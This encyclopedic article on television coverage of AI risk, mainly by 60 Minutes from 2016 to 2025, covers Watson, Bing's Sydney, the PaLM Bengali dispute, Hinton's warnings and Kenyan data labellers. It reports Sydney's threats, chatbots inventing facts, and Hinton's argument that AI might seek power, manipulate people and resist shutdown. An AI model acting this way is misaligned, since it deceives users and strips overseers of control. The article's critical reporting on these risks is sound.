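# 60 Minutes and television coverage of AI risk

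## From IBM Watson to Google's Bard: 60 Minutes on AI up to April 2023

*60 Minutes* is an American television news magazine that CBS has broadcast since September 1968. It runs a few filmed reports on people, institutions and scandals rather than the day's headlines. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject in 2023, when the programme's reporters began to interview the heads of the leading AI companies and some of the scientists who fear what those companies are building. The dangers they discussed range from lost jobs and invented facts to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. How seriously viewers take these dangers depends partly on framing, which is how the programme makers choose what to stress, whom to quote and what to treat as the main question.

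### How a segment is made

An episode consists of segments, self-contained reports of about 13 minutes. For each segment, one correspondent works with a producer and an editor, conducts the interviews and reads the narration that joins them. In a first-person account that Colgate University published, a newcomer to the programme recalls such a team spending months on a single story before showing it to the founder, Don Hewitt, who might well hate it.

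The Television Academy quotes Hewitt as wanting stories packaged as "attractively as Hollywood packages fiction". That meant conflict, a simple structure, quick cutting and issues presented through personalities. Personalities matter most for a technical subject, since viewers learn about a machine largely by watching someone react to it.

The narration states facts in the programme's own voice. Jeff Fager, executive producer from 2004 to 2018, kept a chalkboard of forbidden phrases that included "experts say", according to CBS News' *A guided tour of 60 Minutes*. The rule sensibly discourages lazy attribution, but it also means that a technical claim must either come from a named person on camera or go into the narration as unattributed fact.

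Finally, a television report needs its subject to agree to be filmed. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, declined an on-camera interview for the programme's 2016 report on AI. In 2023, both DeepMind and Google let the programme in to film.

### Watson and Kai-Fu Lee

Correspondent Charlie Rose's 2016 report aired on 9 October, according to UNC Lineberger, the North Carolina cancer centre featured in it. It was mainly about Watson, the IBM system that had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and that IBM had since applied to cancer. CBS News' *Artificial intelligence positioned to be a game-changer*, the transcript of a later repeat, quotes the centre's director, Ned Sharpless, on a test of Watson on 1,000 patients whose cases doctors had already discussed. Watson matched the doctors' findings in 99 percent of the cases. In 30 percent, it also found a treatment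 they had missed, for instance because a trial had opened two weeks earlier.

Those figures count options found, and nothing in the report showed that patients lived longer. The one patient Rose interviewed, Pam Sharpe, died of an infection before she could try the treatment Watson had flagged. Rose also went beyond his evidence elsewhere, telling viewers that the quiz victory had proved a computer "could actually master human language".

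The dangers of AI came up in the second half, when David Hanson, a maker of humanlike robots, warned Rose that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, would not necessarily be benevolent. Rose did not interview the physicist Stephen Hawking or the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but he quoted them on the threat to humanity and asked Andrew Moore, the head of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, about it. Moore replied that his field was building "really smart calculators" and that nobody knew how to make anything so frightening, though someone might take up the question in 30 or 80 years.

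Scott Pelley's interview with Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google executive turned Beijing venture capitalist, aired on 13 January 2019. It presented AI as a way to improve education, through software that reads pupils' faces for signs of confusion and video links that bring top teachers to village schools. It also raised the danger of unemployment. In CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, Lee predicts that automation will displace about 40 percent of the world's jobs in 15 years. When Pelley repeated the figure, Lee qualified it, saying, "I would say displaceable." The trade press kept the stronger wording, as in BigDATAwire's *AI to Displace 40% of World's Jobs, Predicts 'Oracle of AI'* (2019).

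Pelley also asked about governments that use AI to crush dissent, and Lee answered that his firm neither invested in that area nor studied it closely. Lee said artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, would come "not within the next 30 years, and possibly never", and gave the sanctity of the soul as his reason. Pelley's narration was restrained. He said a typical AI system could do one thing well but could not carry that knowledge to another task. He explained fairly clearly how such systems learn from millions of example pictures, but he credited engineers with correcting the mistakes and left out the data labellers, who sort or mark text and images used to train AI systems.

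Two documentaries from the same years gave more time to AI's dangers. Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) focused on superintelligence and autonomous weapons, and Musk, who appears in it, paid for a weekend of free streaming. *In the Age of AI* (2019), from the series *Frontline* on the public broadcaster PBS, covered automation and the rivalry between the United States and China. It also examined at length the Chinese state surveillance that Lee had sidestepped.

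### The Bing chatbot, March 2023

Lesley Stahl's segment on Microsoft's Bing chatbot aired on 5 March 2023, when an estimated 100 million people had used ChatGPT. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's large language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. Microsoft had opened the Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers on 7 February. Reporters soon encountered its alter ego, called Sydney, which produced threats and statements about wanting to steal nuclear codes.

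In CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, Stahl asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about this. Smith conceded that Sydney had "jumped the guardrails" after two hours of a kind of conversation Microsoft had not anticipated, but he did not concede that the company had released the chatbot too soon. He said Microsoft fixed the problem in 24 hours, partly by limiting the number of questions and the length of conversations. He could not say which jobs the technology would displace. He called regulation inevitable because without laws companies would race to the bottom, and said he would probably support an agency for technology like the one that oversees American airlines.

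Stahl spoke of Sydney as if it were alive and asked Smith, "Did you kill her?" Smith had to point out that she had been dealing with a screen. But the segment also showed viewers the chatbots' errors. When asked who Lesley Stahl was, ChatGPT answered that she had worked at NBC for 20 years, when she had in fact worked at CBS. Bing declined to explain how to make a bomb and instead stated that 3 percent of the ice in Antarctic glaciers is penguin urine. Stahl's team checked and found that penguins do not urinate.

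Three people from outside the industry's big companies also commented. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that researchers did not fully understand why the systems behaved better or worse than expected. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had ChatGPT write a news story about a filibuster that never took place, and warned that troll farms could do the same in bulk. Timnit Gebru, who founded an institute for AI ethics, compared chatbots with drugs, which a manufacturer must test and document before sale. All three discussed products already on the market rather than extinction, and Stahl gave them enough time to contradict the executive.

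### Google and DeepMind, April 2023

Six weeks later, by contrast, everyone Pelley interviewed on screen in the 16 April episode worked for Google or its DeepMind laboratory. He mentioned critics only in his narration and did not name them. The business magazine *Fortune* seems to have regarded the interview as publicity, since it ran a newsletter by Fordyce and Murray (2023) titled *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*. Bard was Google's new chatbot, its response to Bing and ChatGPT.

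In CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, Pelley began by asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whether society was prepared for AI. Pichai said that institutions adapt more slowly than the technology changes, but he was optimistic because people had started worrying about AI earlier in its life than they had with any other technology. He expected fake video to do harm on a large scale and wanted regulation, laws against abuse and international treaties. Google was holding back more capable versions of Bard for further testing.

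The demonstration that followed mostly conveyed astonishment. Bard turned a six-word story about unworn baby shoes into a tale of miscarriage and then into verse, and Pelley said he was speechless. He also said that Bard ran on microchips "more than 100-thousand times faster than the human brain". *The AI revolution*, CBS News' companion article, gives the figure as "100 times", and neither version explains what the comparison means. James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, was more sober. He explained that Bard predicts the next word, as a person hearing "peanut butter and" will say "jelly", and that it has no feelings even when its writing suggests it does.

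Pelley's team did catch one failure. Bard answered a question about inflation with a short essay and five book recommendations, but when the team checked some days later, none of the books existed. According to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023), one was *The Inflation Wars: A Modern History*, which Bard attributed to Peter Temin, a real economist. The industry calls such confident invention hallucination, and Pichai said that nobody in the field had solved the problem.

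Pichai then described part of the technology as a "black box", meaning that its makers cannot always tell why a model gave a certain answer or got something wrong. In the sharpest question of the episode, Pelley asked why Google had "turned it loose on society" anyway. "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either," Pichai said, and Pelley returned to the short story without challenging the answer.

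At DeepMind, Raia Hadsell, the vice president for research and robotics, showed small robots playing football. Pelley told viewers that humans had not programmed the robots to play and that they had "learned the game by themselves". More precisely, according to his own report, engineers first used motion capture, recordings of human movement, to teach the program to move like a person. They then gave it one objective, to score. The program tried out moves for about two weeks and kept those that worked. It also played thousands of simulated games. Through this practice it learned to pass and block, which no one had programmed it to do.

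Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, was calmer than Pichai about the pace of change. He called humans "an infinitely adaptable species" and compared AI with smartphones. His best evidence of benefit was a program that works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists' rule of thumb is that a doctoral student needs five years in the laboratory to work out one structure, so the 200 million that DeepMind had processed would have taken a billion years of such work. Pelley introduced AGI as the field's "ultimate goal" but did not ask Hassabis whether it might be dangerous. He mentioned existential risk in one clause of narration, about "those who predict doom", and placed Google in the "optimistic middle".

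### The Bengali claim

The disputed part of the episode lasted well under a minute. Pelley introduced "emergent properties" as the most mysterious issue of all. These are skills that a model shows although its developers did not specifically train it for them. His example was a Google program that he said had adapted "on its own, after it was prompted in the language of Bangladesh", a language "which it was not trained to know". Manyika then said that after "very few amounts of prompting in Bengali", "it can now translate all of Bengali." Fox News reported that the programme's Twitter account repeated the point with the words "never trained to know".

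The program was PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022 and later built into Bard. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, checked the paper in which Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google described PaLM, which listed Bengali in the training data. BuzzFeed News reported that Bengali made up 0.026 percent of the data and quoted Mitchell's explanation that a model trained on Bengali, when prompted in Bengali, "will quite easily slide into what it knows".

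A share of 0.026 percent sounds like almost nothing, but the whole was enormous. PaLM's training data came to 780 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a language model divides text, according to Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, a study of that data by authors who included Google researchers. The sum is short:

780,000,000,000 × 0.00026 ≈ 203,000,000 tokens of Bengali

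The Daily Beast reported roughly 194 million tokens. The two figures nearly match if the percentage excludes computer code, which made up 5 percent of the data, since 0.026 percent of the remaining 741 billion tokens is about 193 million. Fox News printed a share of 0.006 percent, probably a slip, but even that would be 47 million tokens. If a Bengali word takes five tokens, a deliberately high guess, 200 million tokens make 40 million words, or about 400 books of 100,000 words each.

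Pelley's statement was false as any viewer would have understood it, because PaLM's training data included a small library's worth of Bengali text.

Google spokesperson Jason Post defended a narrower claim to BuzzFeed News. He said the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. It had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions, and he said the model had "learned on its own" to do both. This is a fair description of an emergent ability, and it is more interesting than The Daily Beast allowed when it called the whole thing "complete BS". Nobody had specifically trained PaLM on the paired sentences that engineers normally use to build a translation system.

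PaLM's training data nevertheless included translated sentence pairs by accident, because web pages and books often carry a passage in two languages. A month after the broadcast, Briakou and colleagues counted these pairs. They used software to find documents that mixed English with another language, then matched sentences of similar meaning within each document. They found 43,046 pairs for Bengali and English. Pichai had told a developers' conference in 2022 that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", a remark that BuzzFeed News found. The method makes some errors, but hardly enough to make his statement true.

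To test how much the accidental pairs mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained small models with and without them. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, removing the pairs lowered the score of a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by 7.4 points on a standard 100-point scale of translation quality. A model with eight billion parameters lost only around two or three points. The researchers did not repeat the experiment at PaLM's size of 540 billion parameters, but the trend favours Google, because bigger models seem to rely less on ready-made translations.

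Manyika's phrase about "all of Bengali" is less well supported. Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, called it "unscoped" and "unsubstantiated" and asked how anyone had tested it. Briakou and colleagues' results partly answer her question. They cover 1,012 English sentences from Wikipedia. When the prompt included no sample translations, PaLM scored 27.8 out of 100 for overlap with a human translation into Bengali, and about a third of the time it did not reply in Bengali. With five sample translations in the prompt, the score rose to 47.2 and PaLM always replied in Bengali. A little prompting did make a large difference, as Manyika said, but it drew out an ability that the training had already produced. A middling score on encyclopaedia sentences also falls far short of showing that PaLM could translate the whole language.

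Bender's larger complaint was about responsibility. In a blog post that AIwire quotes at length, she called the interview "painful to watch" and Pichai's remark about the human mind a "rhetorical sleight of hand", because Pelley had asked why a company would release a system it does not understand, and companies do not release humans. *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes* (Bjarnason, 2023) quotes a line from the post that connects her complaint to Bengali, saying that people who do not know what is in the training data will naturally find the results surprising. She told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious properties makes it harder to write good regulation. Bender and Mitchell were not neutral. AIwire traces Mitchell's dismissal from Google, and Gebru's, to a critical paper on language models that Bender co-authored. But Mitchell's point about the training data came from Google's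 own publication, which anyone at CBS could have looked up.

A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the passage concerned PaLM and not Bard, which was true but did not answer the objection. The network gave BuzzFeed News no comment on the record and did not reply to Fox News. CBS does correct factual errors. Its transcript of the Kai-Fu Lee interview, for example, carries a note correcting the number of start-ups he had funded from 140 to 50. In 2024 its transcript of the Google episode still included Pelley's sentence about the language of Bangladesh, with no such note. CBS showed the Google report again on 9 July 2023. Pelley's script describes Bard as "mostly self-taught", and a columnist who watched that evening repeated the description without the word "mostly" in *AI, post script* (2023), published in The Madera Tribune, a small Californian newspaper.

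## The warnings of 2023: Geoffrey Hinton and other television interviews

Pelley's April 2023 report on Google mentioned existential risk in one clause. Other programmes had already covered it more that spring, mostly in news interviews a few minutes long.

### March and April

ABC broadcast Rebecca Jarvis's interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 16 March, two days after the company released GPT-4. Altman said people should be happy that OpenAI was "a little bit scared of this". According to Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), he was thinking of people who might use the technology for disinformation or cyberattacks. He did not share the fear of AI that makes its own plans, because a chatbot "waits for someone to give it an input". The Blaze reported that Jarvis then asked whether he was personally afraid.

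Nine days later, CBS aired Brook Silva-Braga's interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist then at Google. Hinton had spent five decades on neural networks, programs that learn by changing the strength of the connections between simple units. Today's chatbots are built on that work. Silva-Braga asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed, put the chance between 0 and 100 percent, and then said it was "not inconceivable". Press reports often quoted those two words without the rest of his answer, which was that sensible people would try to prevent it and that the political system needs everybody to be sensible. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less.

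At a White House briefing on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News cited an expert who said that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Jean-Pierre said a comprehensive process was in place and thanked Doocy for the drama. The White House transcript (2023) marks laughter five times in the exchange. The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", the detention of an American journalist in Russia.

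Doocy's expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes the article Doocy had drawn on, in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die if someone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions. Doocy left out that condition, which made Yudkowsky's extreme prediction sound as if it applied to any AI.

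Elon Musk appeared on Tucker Carlson's Fox News programme on 17 April, the day after Pelley's Google report. In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, Musk said that AI has the potential for "civilizational destruction", with a probability that may be small but is not trivial. The Washington Examiner reported that when Carlson asked whether AI could reach a point where nobody could turn it off, Musk said things were "definitely" heading there. Musk also announced a rival to ChatGPT, which Associated Press covered in *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). He argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would probably spare humans because they are an interesting part of it. Carlson seemed more worried about bias than extinction, and said the "deeper problem" was that programmers could make chatbots lie for political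 ends.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton had resigned from Google, and within ten days he had explained why on several television programmes. He wanted to talk about the risks of AI without having to consider how his words would affect the company. He insisted that he was not denouncing Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly.

Hinton told the BBC that some of the dangers of chatbots were "quite scary". He said they were not yet more intelligent than people but might be soon. He opposed stopping development, because he expected more benefit than harm in the short term and thought China would take the lead if the United States stopped. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* reports all this fairly, but its closing commentary wrongly presents ChatGPT as an example of "the rise of AGI", although ChatGPT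 in 2023 fell well short of that.

On CNN on 2 May, Hinton told Jake Tapper that he wanted to "blow the whistle". Korn reports in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* that Hinton's main reason was that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. Hinton, who had no solution to offer, argued that a much smarter system would have learned manipulation from people and, since it could program, would find ways around restrictions.

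A system that could take control might have no reason to. Geoff Bennett of the *PBS NewsHour* asked Hinton about this on 5 May, and his reply, in the transcript by Bennett and Cuevas, is the clearest argument he made on television that year. He argued that if people give an AI a goal, they may also let it set subgoals, much as a traveller who wants to reach the airport first has to find a taxi. Getting more control is a subgoal that helps with nearly every goal, and a capable system would notice this. It might then seek power to do a reasonable job, and it might manipulate people into handing over that power without their knowing what was happening. Hinton compared them to a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and does not realise that he could refuse both.

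AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. It does not require the machine to be conscious or malicious, and Hinton told Bennett not to confuse the matter with sentience. The argument is weakest where it moves from a useful subgoal to an unlimited one. People usually pursue a subgoal only as far as they need to, and whether an AI would go further depends on how people train it and what limits they set.

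Hinton spoke at greater length to Hari Sreenivasan in *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), an interview *Amanpour and Company* broadcast on 9 May. He explained what had changed his mind. PaLM, the Google model from the Bengali dispute, could explain why his jokes were funny. He had also realised that digital systems can share what they learn. Ten thousand copies of a model can each train on different data and then pool the results by copying their connection strengths, at trillions of bits a second. People have to share what they learn through sentences, which carry perhaps hundreds of bits a second.

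He was also more specific about remedies there than anywhere else. He wanted governments to treat unlabelled AI video like counterfeit money and imprison those who made it for ten years. He estimated that 99 percent of the money went to developing AI and 1 percent to work on its dangers, and said the split should be closer to even. He thought the companies' own researchers would have to do most of the work on keeping control, through many small experiments. He had not signed the March open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He called the request "completely unrealistic", though perhaps a sensible way to get media attention.

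Reporters did not always convey Hinton's warning accurately. On public radio later that month, Allyn (2023) played a clip in which Hinton warned that machines smarter than people might "get bad motives and take control". Allyn then told listeners that Hinton meant something more like disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections. Hinton worried about disinformation too, but in nearly every interview he listed it separately from the risk of machines taking control.

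Other guests gave similar warnings. Connor Leahy, who runs the London safety company Conjecture, told Christiane Amanpour that companies were racing to build systems they did not know how to control. On CNBC on 16 May, David Faber asked Musk what careers he would recommend to his children, and Musk admitted that he had to suspend disbelief to stay motivated in his work. Altman had told ABC in March that his product was a tool very much in human control. On 30 May, he, Hinton and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

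The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Musk on a London stage on 2 November 2023, after his government's summit on AI safety. Musk predicted that eventually nobody would need a job, and he recommended off switches for humanoid robots. Sunak was a friendly host, and the journalists in the room could not ask questions.

### The *60 Minutes* interview

Scott Pelley's interview with Hinton aired on 8 October 2023. CBS posted the video as *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly*. The fullest record of the interview is CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), which is the transcript of a later repeat.

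Pelley opened with short questions. Hinton said that the systems understand, that they are intelligent, and that they have experiences and make decisions based on them "in the same sense as people do". He said they were probably not conscious yet, because they had little self-awareness, but would be in time, and that humans would then be the second most intelligent beings on the planet. He gave no reasons for these claims, and Pelley asked for none beyond a surprised "Yes?" *60 Minutes* had begun with sentience, a subject Hinton had twice steered interviewers away from in May because it muddied his argument.

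Pelley objected that the technology was designed by people, who must therefore know how it works. "No, it wasn't," Hinton said. He explained that people designed the learning algorithm, which he likened to designing the principle of evolution. The algorithm then works through data and produces a complicated network that is good at its task, but nobody fully understands how the network does it. Computer scientists broadly accept this part of his argument.

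In his narration, Pelley used the football robots from his April report to explain how a neural network learns. When a robot scores, he said, a message travels back through the layers of the network, so that correct connections get stronger and wrong ones weaker. This is roughly right. When a language model is trained, a program compares the word the model predicted with the word that came next, calculates how a small change in each connection would reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. Pelley again said that the robots "were not programmed to play soccer", but this time he left out the motion capture that had taught them to move.

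Hinton then argued that machines may already learn better than brains. He said the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knows far more than any person, which suggests "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Those numbers alone don't support his conclusion, because chatbots are also trained on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about three billion words in 70 years. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, well over a hundred times as much text. The segment did not include the point about copies pooling their learning, which would have helped explain how a machine can take in so much.

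Hinton answered the common objection that chatbots don't understand language because they merely predict the next word. He agreed that they predict the next word, but said "you have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately". This argument is sound up to a point, since working out what a sentence means helps a system predict the next word, but it does not show how much the systems of 2023 understood.

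The narration presented a test that Hinton had devised for GPT-4 as a way to "prove it". In the riddle, the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, yellow paint faded to white within a year, and he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 replied that only the blue rooms needed repainting. It added that painting the yellow ones would waste resources and might leave the colour slightly off, a risk that Hinton said he had not thought of. The answer was correct, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have remembered it because Hinton wrote the riddle himself. But one riddle is not proof, and Pelley showed viewers no harder test and no failures. Hinton concluded that GPT-4 "definitely understands" and that in five years such a system might well reason better than people.

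Pelley asked what would follow if AI systems wrote and ran their own computer code. Hinton said they might escape control by using the code to modify themselves, but he did not say how. A chatbot does not change its own network just by writing a program. It would also need access to the files that store the network's connections and to the computers that run it, and Pelley did not ask how it would get that access.

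Pelley did ask why people could not just turn a malevolent system off, a question many viewers must have had. Hinton said that the systems would be able to talk people out of it because they would have learned from every novel ever written and all of Machiavelli. He had put the idea better at a conference in May, when he said that machines unable to pull levers "can certainly get us to pull levers" (Fortune, 2023). Pelley did not follow up, and his narration moved on to Hinton's ancestors and father, who was an authority on beetles.

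Later, when Hinton said that AI might take over from humanity, Pelley asked, as Bennett had on PBS, "Why would they want to?" This time Hinton said only that he was not predicting it, and that it was unclear whether people could stop the machines "ever wanting to". The broadcast did not include his example of the airport and the taxi or his point about the usefulness of power, so the largest audience he reached that year heard his conclusion without the argument for it. Either he did not give the argument or the editors cut it.

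Hinton also spoke in the segment about AI's benefits in health care, where he expected it to do almost entirely good. He said it was already comparable with radiologists at reading medical images and was designing drugs. Pelley could have asked him about his 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In his May interview with Amanpour and Company, Hinton conceded that progress with scans had been slightly slower than he expected.

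The nearer dangers he named included a class of unemployed people whom society no longer values, fake news, bias in hiring and policing, and battlefield robots. He called for experiments to understand AI, government regulation and a world treaty banning military robots. Pelley did not ask what the regulation should require. In May, Hinton had proposed prison terms for unlabelled AI video and an even split of spending, but the broadcast included neither proposal. Pelley reported that Hinton had no regrets, although the BBC had said in May that he regretted his work.

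Hinton said several times that nobody knew what would happen, and he called this his main message. CBS News' companion article, *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, quotes him as saying that people should feel a lot of awe and "a little tiny bit of dread", which is milder than anything in the transcript.

### Agreement and objections

Articles about the interview emphasized different parts of it. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, began with a machine that resists being switched off, then turned to self-awareness. Hinton's own university, the University of Toronto, stressed the decision facing humanity in *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* and quoted him on the enormous uncertainty.

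Pelley interviewed nobody else for the segment. Viewers saw a picture of Hinton with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, and could easily have assumed that the three agreed. Bengio largely agreed with Hinton and had signed the March letter. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), which he and Hinton published with others later in October, asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

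LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June that the fear of a takeover was "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people who expect it to are projecting human nature onto machines. Hinton's argument about subgoals addresses this objection directly, because it does not depend on such a desire. LeCun responded that engineers can build limits into a system's objectives, so the two men's real disagreement was over whether those limits would hold. *60 Minutes* did not tell its viewers about the disagreement.

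Many researchers also doubted that the systems understand. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023), by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and David Krakauer, cites a 2022 survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. They split 51 to 49 percent. Hinton told viewers that it was "crazy" to deny intelligence to a system because it only predicts words. He may well have been right, but Pelley did not tell viewers that researchers were almost evenly divided on a closely related question.

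Timnit Gebru, who had appeared in Lesley Stahl's Bing segment, objected to this emphasis. In a statement about the March letter, she and her co-authors argued that talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data. Bennett raised a similar objection with Hinton on PBS. Hinton replied that he thought present harms were very important and did not want to distract from them. He said he was adding a danger on which countries might cooperate, since none of them wants machines to take over. On CNN, he said that the concerns of Google's earlier critics, including Gebru, were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

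These positions are compatible in principle, since a government can regulate hiring software and also pay for research on controlling superintelligence. But television has limited time for both. Hinton's segment covered present harms only in one answer about jobs and one sentence of narration.

CBS repeated the segment on 16 June 2024 as CBS News' *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly*. A comparison with the subtitles of the original, 60 Minutes' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*, shows that the network updated Hinton's age and the references to earlier reports but changed little else. The repeat added no critic and kept the name "Google's Bard", although Google had renamed Bard Gemini four months earlier.

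### Comedy and documentary

Comedians mostly did not discuss extinction that year. In his report on AI for HBO's *Last Week Tonight*, broadcast on 26 February, John Oliver argued that the problem with current systems was that they were stupid in unpredictable ways. One of his examples was a recruitment program that favoured applicants named Jared who had played lacrosse at school. Like Pelley in his Google report, Oliver covered the black box problem, but he gave it more time and wanted companies to open their systems to inspection.

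The *South Park* episode "Deep Learning", which aired on 8 March, was even less speculative. The harm it depicts is ordinary dishonesty. Schoolboys use ChatGPT to answer their girlfriends' messages and write their essays, and their teacher uses it to mark the essays. ChatGPT wrote part of the script and received a credit.

Netflix's documentary *Unknown: Killer Robots*, released in July, came closer to Hinton's fears, though people initiate all the dangers it shows. It shows military drones that search buildings without a pilot and software that flies fighter aircraft. It also interviews two scientists who changed a drug-discovery program to look for poisons instead of avoiding them. They left it running overnight, and it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours.

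## 2024 and 2025: present harms, company profiles and forecasts of AGI

After the Hinton interview, *60 Minutes* told several different stories about AI. Executives described it as a source of growth, better schooling and medical progress, and some of them also called it dangerous. Workers and parents described harm it had already done. These were the main segments:

| Broadcast | Subject | Correspondent | Main speakers |
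|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2024 | Nvidia, which designs AI chips | Bill Whitaker | Its chief executive and people at three firms that use its chips |
| 24 November 2024 | Data labellers in Kenya | Lesley Stahl | Workers and a civil rights activist |
| December 2024 | Khanmigo, an AI tutor | Anderson Cooper | Its creator, his staff, OpenAI's president, and teachers and pupils at one school |
| 20 April 2025 | Google DeepMind | Scott Pelley | Its chief executive |
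| 18 May 2025 | Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons | Sharyn Alfonsi | Its founder |
| 16 November 2025 | Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude | Anderson Cooper | Its chief executive and staff |
| 7 December 2025 | Character.AI, a chatbot platform | Sharyn Alfonsi | Parents, two campaigners and a psychologist |

Whitaker mostly told the story of how Jensen Huang built Nvidia. Quartz reported that when Whitaker asked about jobs, Huang said he had never seen a company's earnings rise without it hiring more people. In CBS News' *Sal Khan wants an AI tutor for every student*, Cooper presented Khanmigo as a help to pupils and teachers. 266 American school districts were trying it out. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, argued that autonomous weapons promote peace by scaring adversaries, according to CBS News.

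### Data labellers in Kenya

Stahl's segment was about the people who prepare training data, whom Pelley had left out when he explained machine learning in 2019. In Rev's transcript, *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, Naftali Wambalo, a mathematics graduate in Nairobi, describes spending eight hours a day drawing boxes around objects in pictures and labelling them so that a program could learn to recognise a television or a microwave.

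Wambalo and two others Stahl interviewed had worked for Sama, an American outsourcing company that hired for Meta and OpenAI. They earned about $2 an hour before tax. The programme obtained documents in which OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker, so a worker received about 16 percent of the price. Sama had to cover its other costs from the rest, and Stahl did not establish how much was profit. Sama called the wage fair for the region. One of the workers said the wage left nothing to save. Time magazine had published the $12.50 rate in January 2023, but Stahl brought it to a much broader audience.

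The jobs were also insecure. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist, said some contracts ran for a month, others for a week or for days. Workers said they often had only seconds for a complicated task. If they finished a six-month project in three months, they lost the remaining pay and got fried chicken and a soda as thanks. Sama denied pushing them to work faster than its projects required.

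Their gravest complaint was about the material they had to view. Wambalo looked at pornography, hate speech and violence all day, including killings and the abuse of children, to train software to filter it out. Another worker had expected a translation job. The workers described flashbacks, isolation and a damaged marriage. Sama said that licensed professionals had provided counselling, but the workers said they had needed trauma specialists.

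Nearly 200 workers were suing Sama and Meta, and one of them told Stahl that a psychiatric evaluation had found that all of them were ill. Stahl did not interview a psychiatrist and spoke only to people with grievances, so the segment could not show how common such illness is. Sama, which had ended the projects, refused an on-camera interview. Meta and OpenAI said they were committed to safe conditions, fair wages and access to counselling.

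Stahl also met people who had found piecework through Remotasks, a website run by the American company Scale AI. They said the site closed their accounts just before payday for supposed violations and kept the money. The company replied that it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines. Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024, as workers began to complain publicly. Wako-Ojiwa said that Kenya's labour law was about 20 years old and did not cover digital work, but that companies could move to a neighbouring country if Kenya tightened it.

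The blog Pixel Envy judged the report worth watching but less comprehensive than earlier print journalism. The report's weakest part was Stahl's opening, where she said AI was "not very likely" to make humans obsolete because it would always need people to label new things. Even if that is true, it is little reason to think other jobs are safe.

The work continued after the broadcast. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes a Kenyan who labelled pornography for eight hours a day and then, in a second job, wrote the messages sent by sex chatbots that were supposedly AI.

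### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI is an app and website where users talk with chatbots that play characters. Alfonsi interviewed Cynthia Montoya and Wil Peralta, whose 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, had died by suicide two years earlier. They said they had carefully monitored her life online but had never heard of the app. Montoya says in CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025) that she had believed Juliana was texting friends.

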